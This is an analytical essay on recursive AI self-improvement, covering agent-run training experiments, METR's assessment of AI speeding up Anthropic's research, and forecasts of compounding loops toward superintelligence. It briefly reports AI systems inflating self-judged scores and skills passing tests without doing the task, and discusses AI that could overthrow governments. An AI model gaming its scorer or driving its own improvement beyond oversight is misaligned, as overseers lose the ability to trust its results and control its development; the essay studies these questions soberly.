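In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy used an agent called Autoresearch to try to speed up the training of Nanochat, his small chatbot. Nanochat is about as capable as GPT-2, and Karpathy had already cut its training time from three hours to just over two. According to *What does “recursive self-improvement” mean for the technology?*, the agent cut this to 1 hour 48 minutes in two days and 1 hour 39 minutes five days later, and Karpathy said he didn't touch anything.

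The agent saved more than six minutes a day over the first two days and less than two minutes a day over the next five. Two measurements are too few to establish a trend, but they fit the usual pattern of finding the easy savings first.

Autoresearch could work this quickly because each experiment lasted only five minutes. It's harder to run such a loop on a large model, where one trial can take weeks and repeating it to check that the result wasn't luck uses as much computing power again.

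### A-Evolve-Training

Shi, He and colleagues (2026), in *A-Evolve-Training*, tested self-improvement at Amazon by having AI agents work on the post-training of Nvidia's Nemotron model with 30 billion parameters. Post-training is the training that follows pretraining. The agents could change the data, code and settings used for it. In each of four rounds, one of eight identical agents ran an unchanged baseline and the other seven explored different changes. Another agent then rewrote the plan for the next round. The work took several weeks on clusters of Nvidia's H200 chips.

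The agents had an internal test, and they also entered a public competition in which people trained the same base model to solve logic puzzles:

| Round | Internal score | Competition score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final score put the system eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, and the best human entry scored 0.87. Shi and colleagues find the third round more interesting. The agents had raised the internal score sharply by training on equation puzzles, an obvious weak spot, but the competition score barely moved. Under the next plan, the agents were to stop trying to raise the internal score and look for changes that would help in the competition.

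Shi and colleagues call this a discovery because the system changed what it counted as evidence. The behaviour is useful but less independent than it sounds, because the agents had fixed instructions to trust the competition score over the internal one and to watch for a gap between the two. The agents also saw the competition score after each round and used it to choose what to try next, so it can't serve as an untouched final test. Shi and colleagues ran the whole campaign only once.

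The rounds built on one another less than the table suggests. Each began with the same base model and the same human-checked code. Only the plan carried over, including recommended settings and a list of dead ends. An earlier design, in which specialised agents built on one another's unfinished work, failed because accidental changes accumulated along with the intended ones. The system also completed the process on models with 120 billion and 550 billion parameters, but Shi and colleagues had no human results to compare it with.

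### Improving and getting better at improving

None of these experiments had a model retrain itself and then use the retrained model to do the next round of research:

| Experiment | What improved | What made the improvements |
|---|---|---|
| STOP | A program that improves programs | The same program, using a fixed GPT-4 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's scaffold | The same agent, using a fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
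| AlphaEvolve | Algorithms, including some for training Gemini | Gemini models that stayed fixed during each run |
| Autoresearch | The training of a small chatbot | A separate agent |
| A-Evolve-Training | The training of a 30-billion-parameter model | Separate agents |

Even a loop that did all this could get better at its task without getting better at improving. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, explain why a rising score isn't enough to tell which has happened. Suppose any improver would add 0.1 to program A's score and 0.8 to program B's. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one seems eight times better, although the two are equally good. Conversely, an improver can seem to be getting worse while it is getting better, because gains can shrink as a program nears its maximum score.

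The solution is a swap test, in which researchers give an earlier and a later improver the same starting system and budget, then compare what each produces. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, researchers would have the original agent and the best evolved agent each improve the same scaffold.

Zhang and colleagues instead compared their full system with a version in which the original agent did all the rewriting. That version's gains soon tapered off, while the full system kept improving. This is decent evidence that letting the improver change helped over the whole run. But the two runs produced different agents along the way, so the improvers weren't rewriting the same agents. Apart from this comparison, Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent with a higher coding score is better at rewriting itself, because that is a coding task.

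STOP came closer to a swap test, because the original and fourth-round improvers worked on the same starting programs. The fourth-round improver was clearly better at improving those programs. This doesn't show that it was better at improving improvers, and Zelikman and colleagues warn that a system can get better at one without getting better at the other.

Few other studies have run the test. Chen and colleagues examined 114 studies of self-improving systems, 90 of which described their own system as recursive self-improvement. Of those 90:

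- 60% tested the final system on tasks that had played no part in choosing changes;
- 22% ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results;
- 26 studies claimed to have produced a better improver, but only 4 of them ran a swap test with matched budgets.

An AI assistant did most of the first reading and made many mistakes. In a sample of 30 studies, it disagreed with a human reader 177 times, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of those cases. The human reader's figures for the first two items were lower still, at 45% and 14%. The figure of four is more reliable because people checked all the comparisons of improvers.

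Researchers have occasionally tested whether AI systems get better at making improvements, but a single successful swap test wouldn't show that the gains compound. The test would have to succeed repeatedly, with a larger advantage each time.

Repeating the loop matters because a score can rise by luck alone. Chen and colleagues imagine a system that tries 99 changes, none of which helps, and keeps each one that happens to beat the best score so far. On average it will keep about four. By a rough calculation, if all 80 of the Darwin Gödel Machine's new agents had truly been as good as the first, at 20%, the best of their scores on 60 tasks would still have been around 32% by chance. The actual best score, 50%, was well above that.

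### Five levels of self-improvement

*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 paper by Duan and co-authors from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, treats improvement at improving as the top of a five-level scale. CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve* describes the levels roughly as follows:

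- Level 1: the AI carries out improvement procedures that people have designed.
- Level 2: it chooses how to upgrade itself.
- Levels 3 and 4: it works out what new information or experience it needs, and adapts to changes after its release.
- Level 5: it keeps refining the methods that it uses to improve AI.

An improvement counts as recursive self-improvement only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to the system's successors, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers doesn't qualify.

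The scale measures how much of the process the AI controls, not how large the gains are. In 2023, STOP rewrote the program that made its improvements, which is a narrow version of level 5, but it made only modest progress on small puzzles. AlphaEvolve worked on problems that people had chosen and scored, yet it saved Google a large amount of computing.

Duan and co-authors give no date for reaching level 5. They expect software engineering to reach it more easily than robotics or scientific discovery. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that the paper describes a gradual handover, so there may never be an obvious last model that people built.

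### Why the gains level off

A fixed model limits what a better scaffold can achieve. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the evolved scaffold scored 50% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, without further evolution, 59.5% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Any plateau at 50% would therefore have been partly due to the older model. The original scaffold, however, did no better with the newer model than with the older one. STOP depended on the model even more, improving with GPT-4 but getting worse with GPT-3.5.

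Gains can also slow because a benchmark leaves little room for improvement. A-Evolve-Training gained two points in each of its first two rounds and one point in each of the next two. By then it was one point behind the best of thousands of entries, all built from the same model, so there may have been little left to gain from that model on those puzzles. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) describes ten rounds of self-training with two Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. Both models improved substantially at household tasks in a text-based simulation and gained in later rounds on simulated science tasks, but their scores changed little on questions answered with a search tool. The paper attributes the difference to how much the models could still learn from each task. A researcher who had tested only the search questions might have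 concluded that the method had reached its limit.

When a system is scored badly, its score can keep rising after its real ability has stopped improving. Chen and colleagues cite a study in which a model judged its own answers and accepted more and more of them, while the proportion that were correct stayed the same. In another, a robot's new skills repeatedly passed their tests but never completed the task they were for. A better test might restart progress, as it seemed to in A-Evolve-Training's fourth round, when the competition score rose again by one point, although a rise that small in a single campaign could be luck.

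A plateau caused by the model, the benchmark or the scorer isn't a general limit on self-improvement, because researchers can replace any of them. None of these experiments tested for a general limit, which would require repeatedly replacing whichever of the three was limiting progress and seeing whether progress still stopped.

### Bentley's objection

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, thinks these experiments leave out most of what real self-improvement requires. In Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* (2026), he calls the idea of AIs "magically" generating better AIs by themselves "nonsense". He points out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades. He says that to improve recursively, a system must also enhance its own training and hardware, "and test it exhaustively in real world settings".

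He is right that no experiment here did all of this, though some did parts of it. A-Evolve-Training changed how one model was trained, but it didn't change the model that did the research. AlphaEvolve proposed a small simplification to a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, but a company still had to design the rest of the chip and have it made.

Recursive self-improvement does not require everything on Bentley's list. A loop that improves only software can still produce better successors on the same chips. Whether it could produce runaway growth without better hardware depends on the returns to software research and on how much compute its experiments need. Bentley's objection is more persuasive as a reason to doubt that gains on coding tasks and puzzles will carry over to everything else.

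Der Spiegel (2026) reports similar doubts from another critic, Yang. He argues that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break that goal into smaller tasks itself. Today people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a partial exception, because its agents read their own logs and chose which features to add, but people chose the benchmark. Yang also thinks AI is still poor at judging its own results. A-Evolve-Training supports this view, since its agents recognised that their internal score was inflated only by comparing it with an outside score.

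## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI is probably already speeding up AI research, at least at Anthropic. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, judged that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had been up to October 2025, and that AI was probably the main reason. The estimate is rough, and Anthropic has kept most of the best evidence secret. Even if the estimate is right, the speedup could be a one-off gain or the start of a loop that keeps accelerating.

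### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published their assessment on 5 November. They wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of the change was due to AI, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress.

The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared, which includes benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, internal surveys, and records of how much code people merged and how much the company spent on running agents. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

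The main measure was the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Before October 2025, Anthropic's models had been gaining 15 to 16 points a year. METR found that scores had since risen 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Judging from everything they had seen, METR's staff also think Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Most of the team, but not all, held this view, according to the German translation of METR's text in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. METR had previously considered a large acceleration unlikely, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends so heavily on compute.

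### Was it just more compute?

AI companies were already increasing training compute quickly before October 2025, so the old pace includes the effect of that growth. Compute can explain the new pace only if it began to grow faster. Suppose a company triples its training compute every year and its models gain 15 points a year. If compute triples again but the models gain 29 points, something else must account for most of the extra 14 points.

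METR had the training compute figures needed for this comparison, covering many areas of Anthropic's work. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, but outsiders largely cannot check this.

The finding doesn't cover the compute that Anthropic uses to run finished models. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball points out that much of the company's coding, experiment design and data analysis now depends on this "inference" compute, which every leading AI company has increased enormously. He also mentions two sceptics, David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, both writing in a personal capacity. They objected that the study lacked empirical rigour, partly because of the redactions, and that spending on compute seemed to be growing even faster than Anthropic's capabilities.

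AI could still be speeding up research, even though the point about inference compute is a good one. A company can get more work from AI by running more agents or by running better ones. If Anthropic mostly ran more agents, the pace of research would stop rising once it could no longer afford to add them. If the agents got better, each new model could speed up work on the next without extra spending. METR saw how Anthropic's spending on agents changed over time, which should help to separate the effect of more agents from that of better ones.

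### How much is due to AI?

METR's tentative estimate is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, a figure that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports along with METR's warning that it is very uncertain. If the old pace was 1 and the new pace is 2, AI would account for 0.8 of the increase, and Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 without it. AI would then be making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The result changes a lot with the size of the overall acceleration:

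| Pace compared with before | Pace without AI's contribution | AI's effect on the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.06× | 1.2× |
| 2× | 1.2× | 1.7× |
| 3× | 1.4× | 2.1× |

This calculation ignores any help that AI was already giving before October 2025.

The 80% figure is less certain than the acceleration itself, because there is no comparable company working without Claude to measure Anthropic against. METR thinks that other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025, and that AI's share has grown since.

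People still direct the work. Staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints a reply from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He said METR had concluded that AI can't yet make the biggest contributions to model training without people. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and said AI was speeding up Anthropic's research by an amount that was hard to quantify.

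### The estimate depends on the analysis

Lorica reports that METR's estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and that the figure falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models.

Such estimates can vary partly because they depend on the starting date chosen. In April 2026 Anthropic estimated how much its progress had sped up by the time of Claude Mythos Preview. Scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before if the faster trend began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. The later starting date leaves very few models on the new trend, so one big jump greatly affects the estimate.

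The drop to 1.4 could mean that part of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up. METR acknowledges that the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make later growth look fast by comparison. Even so, a 1.4-fold increase is substantial, since ten months would bring as much progress as fourteen did at the old rate.

Adding unreleased models has the opposite effect. Anthropic had published an estimate of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and Infobae reports that METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that the company had not released. Three of these finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

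The AECI also concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at messier work. A doubling on the index therefore doesn't necessarily mean the models are twice as useful, or twice as good at choosing research questions.

METR also gives reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had increased further just before the assessment ended, and the AECI has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. These reasons make it harder to conclude that the true figure must be below 2, but they don't make the estimate more precise.

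### What Anthropic kept secret

METR gave a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and say whether they depended on redacted material.

According to Zvi, the redactions included METR's analysis of bottlenecks. This is a serious gap, because one of the main conclusions is that METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. METR says it isn't confident in that conclusion because its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more. With the analysis redacted, outsiders can't check what caused those changes.

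Publishing the redacted evidence wouldn't have removed all the uncertainty. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. METR accepts that the public has to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

McCandlish defended the redactions, writing that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a reasonable concern, but the secrecy also suits Anthropic, which is competing with those companies and preparing to sell shares to the public. Fast progress might please investors, but Anthropic's own safety policy treats very fast progress as a danger sign. It's therefore hard to guess which way the company's interests would bias the evidence it chose to release.

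METR has some independence. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that the group relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees offices, company computers and access similar to that of its own risk assessment teams, which could make later assessments easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that these employees can publish without Anthropic's approval, with redactions only for matters such as customer data and certain details of how models are built.

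### Staff estimates of their own productivity

Employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated in October that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. A few months earlier, when they were using Claude Mythos 5, they had estimated half that, according to The Indian Express.

METR considered these answers very weak evidence because they came from informal polls on Slack, a workplace messaging service, and people had put little effort into answering. A company's rate of progress also depends on more than individual productivity. An engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may spend much of the week waiting for a training run, and some of the extra code may not be worth much.

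The 12-fold estimate could be compatible with a doubled pace. If researchers' labour counts for about a third of research effort and compute for the rest, a 12-fold gain in labour raises total effort only about 2.3-fold. But the employees may still be wrong.

People often overestimate how much AI helps them. According to METR's May 2026 report on a survey of AI use, participants in an earlier METR study overestimated how much time AI saved them by an average of 40 percentage points. That is like believing AI cut the time a task took by 20% when it increased it by 20%. Surveys also tend to show larger productivity gains than experiments do, but METR still considers surveys useful because they are cheap and can cover work that experiments miss.

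The experiments themselves give much smaller figures. METR's February 2026 update on its trials with open-source software developers compares three results:

| Group | Change in time per task when using AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Some of the same developers later | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Newly recruited developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

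Both later intervals are consistent with no effect. METR thinks AI probably sped up the work by late 2025, and the gain could be much larger among developers and tasks that weren't in the experiment. The trials also used older AI systems and people outside the AI companies, so they don't measure how useful Anthropic's newest models are to its own staff.

Anthropic staff surveyed in the spring reported a fourfold gain in productivity from AI. But Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests that employees who had thought about the question in detail believed AI was speeding up their labour by closer to 1.5 times.

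### Counting lines of code

Anthropic's engineers each merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. This measure doesn't rely on engineers' impressions of their own speed, but Anthropic says it almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it doesn't account for the code's quality.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concludes from this figure that coding agents alone must have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers (Kwa, 2026). The calculation uses standard economic models and assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree. Claude checked the mathematics, but no person other than Kwa has.

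A simple example shows how much the assumption matters. Suppose code makes up half the value of research work, and the other half stays the same. In a common economic model, eight times as much code raises total output by the square root of eight, or about 2.8-fold. If agents use twice as many lines as people for the same job, the real increase in code is only fourfold, and output doubles. If code also makes up only a third of the value, output rises about 1.6-fold. Kwa's reasoning is useful, but someone needs to measure how much AI-written code is worth before we can rely on the result.

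### Anthropic's risk reports and its filing

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess, among other things, whether automated research could make its models dangerous faster than expected. In May 2026, METR published a review which found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion on this question. METR criticised the report's use of a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions.

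Anthropic concluded in its August report that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed, according to Benzinga (2026). The company was less confident than before, because its models had become so good at its most concrete tests that the tests could no longer measure further improvement. It still rated the risk from automated research as "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026).

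METR reviewed public and private versions of that report, along with other unpublished data. It found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", KSL reports. However, the two headline figures don't directly contradict each other, because Anthropic was comparing research with and without AI, while METR was comparing the present pace with an earlier one. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, the calculation above implies that research moves about 1.7 times as fast with AI as without it, which is still less than twice as fast.

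Anthropic then became less cautious. A few days before METR published, the company amended the filing that American firms must make before selling shares to the public. Hyperdimensional quotes the company's warning in the filing that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Ajeya Cotra of METR read the policy alongside her colleagues' assessment and thought Anthropic had already crossed that threshold. McCandlish promised a further report on where Anthropic stands. The warning shows that the company was taking the possibility seriously, but it isn't a measurement, since companies use such filings to protect themselves against later complaints.

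### How much of the research does AI lead?

Anthropic's index of AI-led research rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The Random Archivist's *2027* adds that AI was at least collaborating with the researchers in more than 90% of the tasks, and that about 30,000 agents were active at once on the company's main internal platform that month.

The index measures who does the work, so AI leading 26% of research doesn't mean that research is 26% faster. AI might lead tasks that weren't slowing research down, or do them no faster than people would have. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings, as it acknowledged when it published them. Still, the rise is too large to dismiss, and if the ratings are even roughly right, Claude's role changed a great deal in six months.

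The company also tests how much Claude can speed up the code used to train a model. Claude's results rose from about a threefold speed-up to about 52-fold with Claude Mythos Preview. A skilled person reaches about a fourfold speed-up in four to eight hours, according to Winsome Marketing's *Anthropic Just Showed Us AI Building Itself*.

This is strong evidence that Claude had become very good at one kind of research engineering, but Anthropic's own training runs did not become 52 times faster. The test started with code that left a lot of room for improvement, as the human result shows. Companies have spent years improving the code for their largest models, and gains there are much smaller. AlphaEvolve, for example, cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

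### OpenAI and Google

In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it meant a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By August, its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every day a person worked, according to The Random Archivist. The figure measures how much researchers used the agents, not how much the agents achieved. Help Net Security reported that people had to intervene in over half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours.

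On 17 November OpenAI published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra and the related model Sol, which describes the models' abilities and risks. The Random Archivist reports that Astra was the first model OpenAI had released to outside users with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement. Sol did not reach that level. In one test of how much the models could speed up the training of a small language model, Astra cut the training time by an average of 43% and Sol cut it by 15%. The tests used short experiments on a single type of chip, so they don't show how much Astra would help with a full-sized model.

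Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next models. Chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors two weeks later that AI was already speeding up training and releases. Neither statement included a measurement comparable to Anthropic's.

Ramez Naam drew the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. In September he argued that the company's results on real research tasks were roughly flat and showed how weak the self-improvement loop was. One section of his essay is titled "We're Not Seeing Signs of Acceleration".

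METR's assessment, published about five weeks later, counts against that heading, at least for Anthropic. Naam couldn't have seen the unreleased models that raised the estimate. But the assessment is consistent with his broader claim that the loop is too weak to sustain itself, since a company can work twice as fast with AI's help without the loop being self-sustaining. Research can also speed up while AI's results on complete research tasks stay flat, because people can give AI parts of tasks it can't finish alone.

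### Can AI do a whole research project?

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome.

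Two papers are a very small sample, and both companies have since built stronger models. The test is still valuable because it used questions with no published answer, and the judges had worked on them themselves. The result also fits what METR heard at Anthropic, that agents do much of the work while people decide its direction.

Agents did better on an easier problem. In RSI Arena, researchers gave each of ten leading agents a budget for experiments and a base language model, one that has only been pretrained. All ten turned it into a working assistant. The Random Archivist reports that the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, closed a median of 76% of the gap between the base model and a reference version that had already been trained further. Closing the whole gap would only have matched a model that people already knew how to make.

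The missing ability seems to be judgement about which experiments are worth running. On TasteVal, a benchmark for this judgement, the apparent rate of improvement depends heavily on the measure. Performance had recently been doubling about every three months when measured by experimental compute, but every 14.6 months by a stricter measure, the quality of the final result on a fixed budget. A forecast based only on the first figure would have AI catching up with human researchers much sooner than one based on the second.

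### Why a doubled pace isn't yet runaway growth

Anthropic has claimed, in an argument quoted by The Decoder, that its data imply a "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never develops good research judgement, because each engineer gets far more done when Claude handles the routine work. But that could raise the pace of research only once. For the acceleration to compound, each better model has to raise the pace again.

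Suppose a company's models gain 15 points a year on a capabilities index, and then gain 30 in one year. Three different processes could produce that year:

| Year | One-off jump | Lasting change of pace | Compounding loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| First | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Second | 15 | 30 | 60 |
| Third | 15 | 30 | 120 |

In the first case, something like an unusually large model adds 15 points and has no further effect. In the second, AI makes research permanently twice as fast, but newer AI doesn't speed it up further. In the third, each year's improvement doubles the pace again. Gaining a steady number of points each year on this kind of index corresponds roughly to steady exponential growth in efficiency, so only the last column shows runaway growth.

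METR's data cover about a year after the change, which Zvi thinks is enough to rule out the first case. He writes that, from the public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once at Mythos and otherwise continued at the old rate, but that the later internal models don't fit that pattern. This is a fair reading of the trend, but it doesn't rule out the second or third case.

AI progress has sped up lastingly before, for reasons that needn't involve AI doing research. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures it examined. The best explanation on those three was a split between older models and reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and also improved two to three times as fast as older models. Several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't determine a precise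 growth rate. A new training method can therefore produce an acceleration as large as the one METR found.

Growth can seem to accelerate even when each component is growing at a steady rate. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI progress, gives an example in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Yet OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold. The total grew faster because Anthropic became a larger share of it. A benchmark index could accelerate in the same way if it gave more weight over time to skills that were already improving quickly.

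METR would have to repeat its measurement to tell a lasting change from a compounding loop. Evidence of a loop would be a further rise in the pace, beyond what the growth of compute could explain. The rise would also have to be large, because METR's present interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate. If the pace went from 1.9 to 2.3 over the next year, both figures would be well inside that interval, and nobody could be sure that anything had changed. People who extrapolate the current figures to a date for full automation are assuming they already know whether the speedup compounds.

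Productivity estimates from staff rose from fourfold to about sixfold and then 12-fold as the models improved. This looks like early evidence for compounding, but the same pattern could appear without it if people exaggerate more as they become more enthusiastic about AI.

Anthropic could test the loop more directly by randomly assigning some research teams to keep using an older model for a few months while others switched to the newest one. If the teams with the new model made more progress with the same compute, the difference would measure how much the newer model sped up research. Repeating the experiment with each new model would show whether the speedup was growing, shrinking or staying the same. The teams with the older model might fall behind, but the experiment would avoid most of the problems with surveys and lines of code.

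## How far could a compounding loop go, and does the danger depend on it?

A loop could compound and still deliver only a few extra years' worth of progress before it hit a limit. How far it goes depends on how much software can still improve and how quickly new systems can take over the research. The danger depends partly on the loop, because a faster one leaves less time to find and fix problems. But steady progress could also produce systems that people can't control.

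### How much progress would fit into a year?

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated how much AI progress would follow once AI could do all AI research. They held compute fixed, so every gain had to come from better software. They estimated about a 60% chance that at least three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that at least ten years would.

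A year of progress here means a year at the recent pace, which includes the gains from extra chips. Algorithmic efficiency and compute have each been growing roughly threefold a year, so their combined gain is about tenfold a year. To compress three years of progress into one, software alone would have to become about a thousand times more efficient in twelve months, and to compress ten years into one, about ten billion times.

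That requires a lot of room for improvement. Davidson and Houlden assumed that software could become between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times more efficient before it reached its limits, which leaves room for about six to sixteen years of progress. At the low end of that range, a ten-year jump is impossible however fast the loop runs.

If growth runs away, the last stretch before the limits takes hardly any extra time. In the runaway case worked through earlier, the first doubling of efficiency took a year and each later one took 76% as long as the one before. The first 20 doublings, a gain of about a million times, take just under 4.2 years. The next 33, which bring the total gain to about 10¹⁶, take roughly another week. Nobody could train and test dozens of new systems in a week, so the time needed to build each generation would probably limit growth long before the software reached its limits. If growth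 slows instead, the distance to the limits hardly matters, because the loop may never get near them.

Estimates of how far a compounding loop could go are mostly guesswork. Davidson asked various people how software could become more efficient than the human brain and by how much it might do so, then had others review the results. In a comment on the work, he called these estimates especially speculative and agreed that the real uncertainty is far wider than the model's range. He accepted that a wider range would put more probability on very dramatic explosions. A wider range should presumably also include limits below a millionfold gain, which would make the jump smaller.

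### Cotra's extrapolation

Davidson and Houlden started from full automation, which hasn't happened. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, started from METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled. She argued that researchers must already be working much more than twice as fast:

1. Progress comes from training compute and from better algorithms. Compute hasn't sped up, so algorithms must account for the whole acceleration. If each supplied half of the old pace, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
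2. Better algorithms come from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally, in a simple economic model, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. That makes it four- to ninefold.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. To keep up the new pace, the help from AI has to keep growing, so after several months it may need to be about tenfold.

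Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, illustrates the first two steps with an analogy. If the physicists at Los Alamos had thought twice as fast, they would not have had an atomic bomb in half the time. Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. She doesn't think Anthropic could have achieved that speed-up by hiring any number of people.

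The extrapolation then adds compounding. Better models should speed up researchers still more, which brings the next models sooner. Cotra concludes that, if this happens, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year".

A simplified calculation (not Cotra's own model) shows how a doubling can lead to such a short date. On METR's figures, the past year brought about two years' worth of progress at the old pace. Suppose that every further two years' worth doubles the pace again. The next stretch then takes six months, the one after it three, and so on, so that they all fit into a year. The date is very sensitive to the assumed doubling:

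| Each stretch multiplies the pace by | Length of the next stretch | Time for all later stretches |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 months | 1 year |
| 1.4 | 8.6 months | 2.5 years |
| 1.2 | 10 months | 5 years |
| 1 | 12 months | No end date |

A minimum generation time also changes the result. If no stretch can take less than three months, the coming year in the first row brings six years' worth of progress. That would still be an enormous jump, but nobody knows whether it would be enough for superintelligence.

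Cotra, who works at METR, notes that she took no part in the assessment and hasn't seen the unredacted report. She says the tenfold figure is very uncertain and could be substantially too high or too low. She notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported, but METR gave the staff's figure little weight. She also makes her conclusion about superintelligence conditional on compounding, which one doubling can't establish.

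The assumption in her second step that makes today's speed-up in labour look so large also makes it harder for the speed-up to compound. If labour supplies only half of research effort and the stock of chips is fixed, runaway growth in software requires returns to software research (r) above 2. Only the highest of the estimates in this debate is that high. The difficulty could be smaller in practice, because Anthropic's stock of chips is growing and a more capable model may be worth more than extra copies of an old one.

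O'Shei (2026) makes the practical version of this objection in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, arguing that however fast engineers become, they still need chips, power and clean data to test an idea.

### How forecasters reacted

METR's report changed several prominent forecasts. Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method of training chatbots from human ratings and later headed safety at the US government's main AI agency, now expects much faster progress within a year or two. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports Patel's summary of Christiano's view, which is that without a slowdown there is a one in three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

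Zvi had been warning of short timelines for months, but he thinks some people's timelines are now too short. In *Quickly, There's No Time* he puts the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence in that year as the baseline. He notes that small changes in how fast an exponential accelerates can shift the dates dramatically, as in the table above, so he wants plans that work whether or not the crucial events come in 2027.

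These judgements come from experienced people and draw on more than METR's figure. But several of those people revised their views at the same time because of the same report, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached it separately.

### Is AI research like mathematics?

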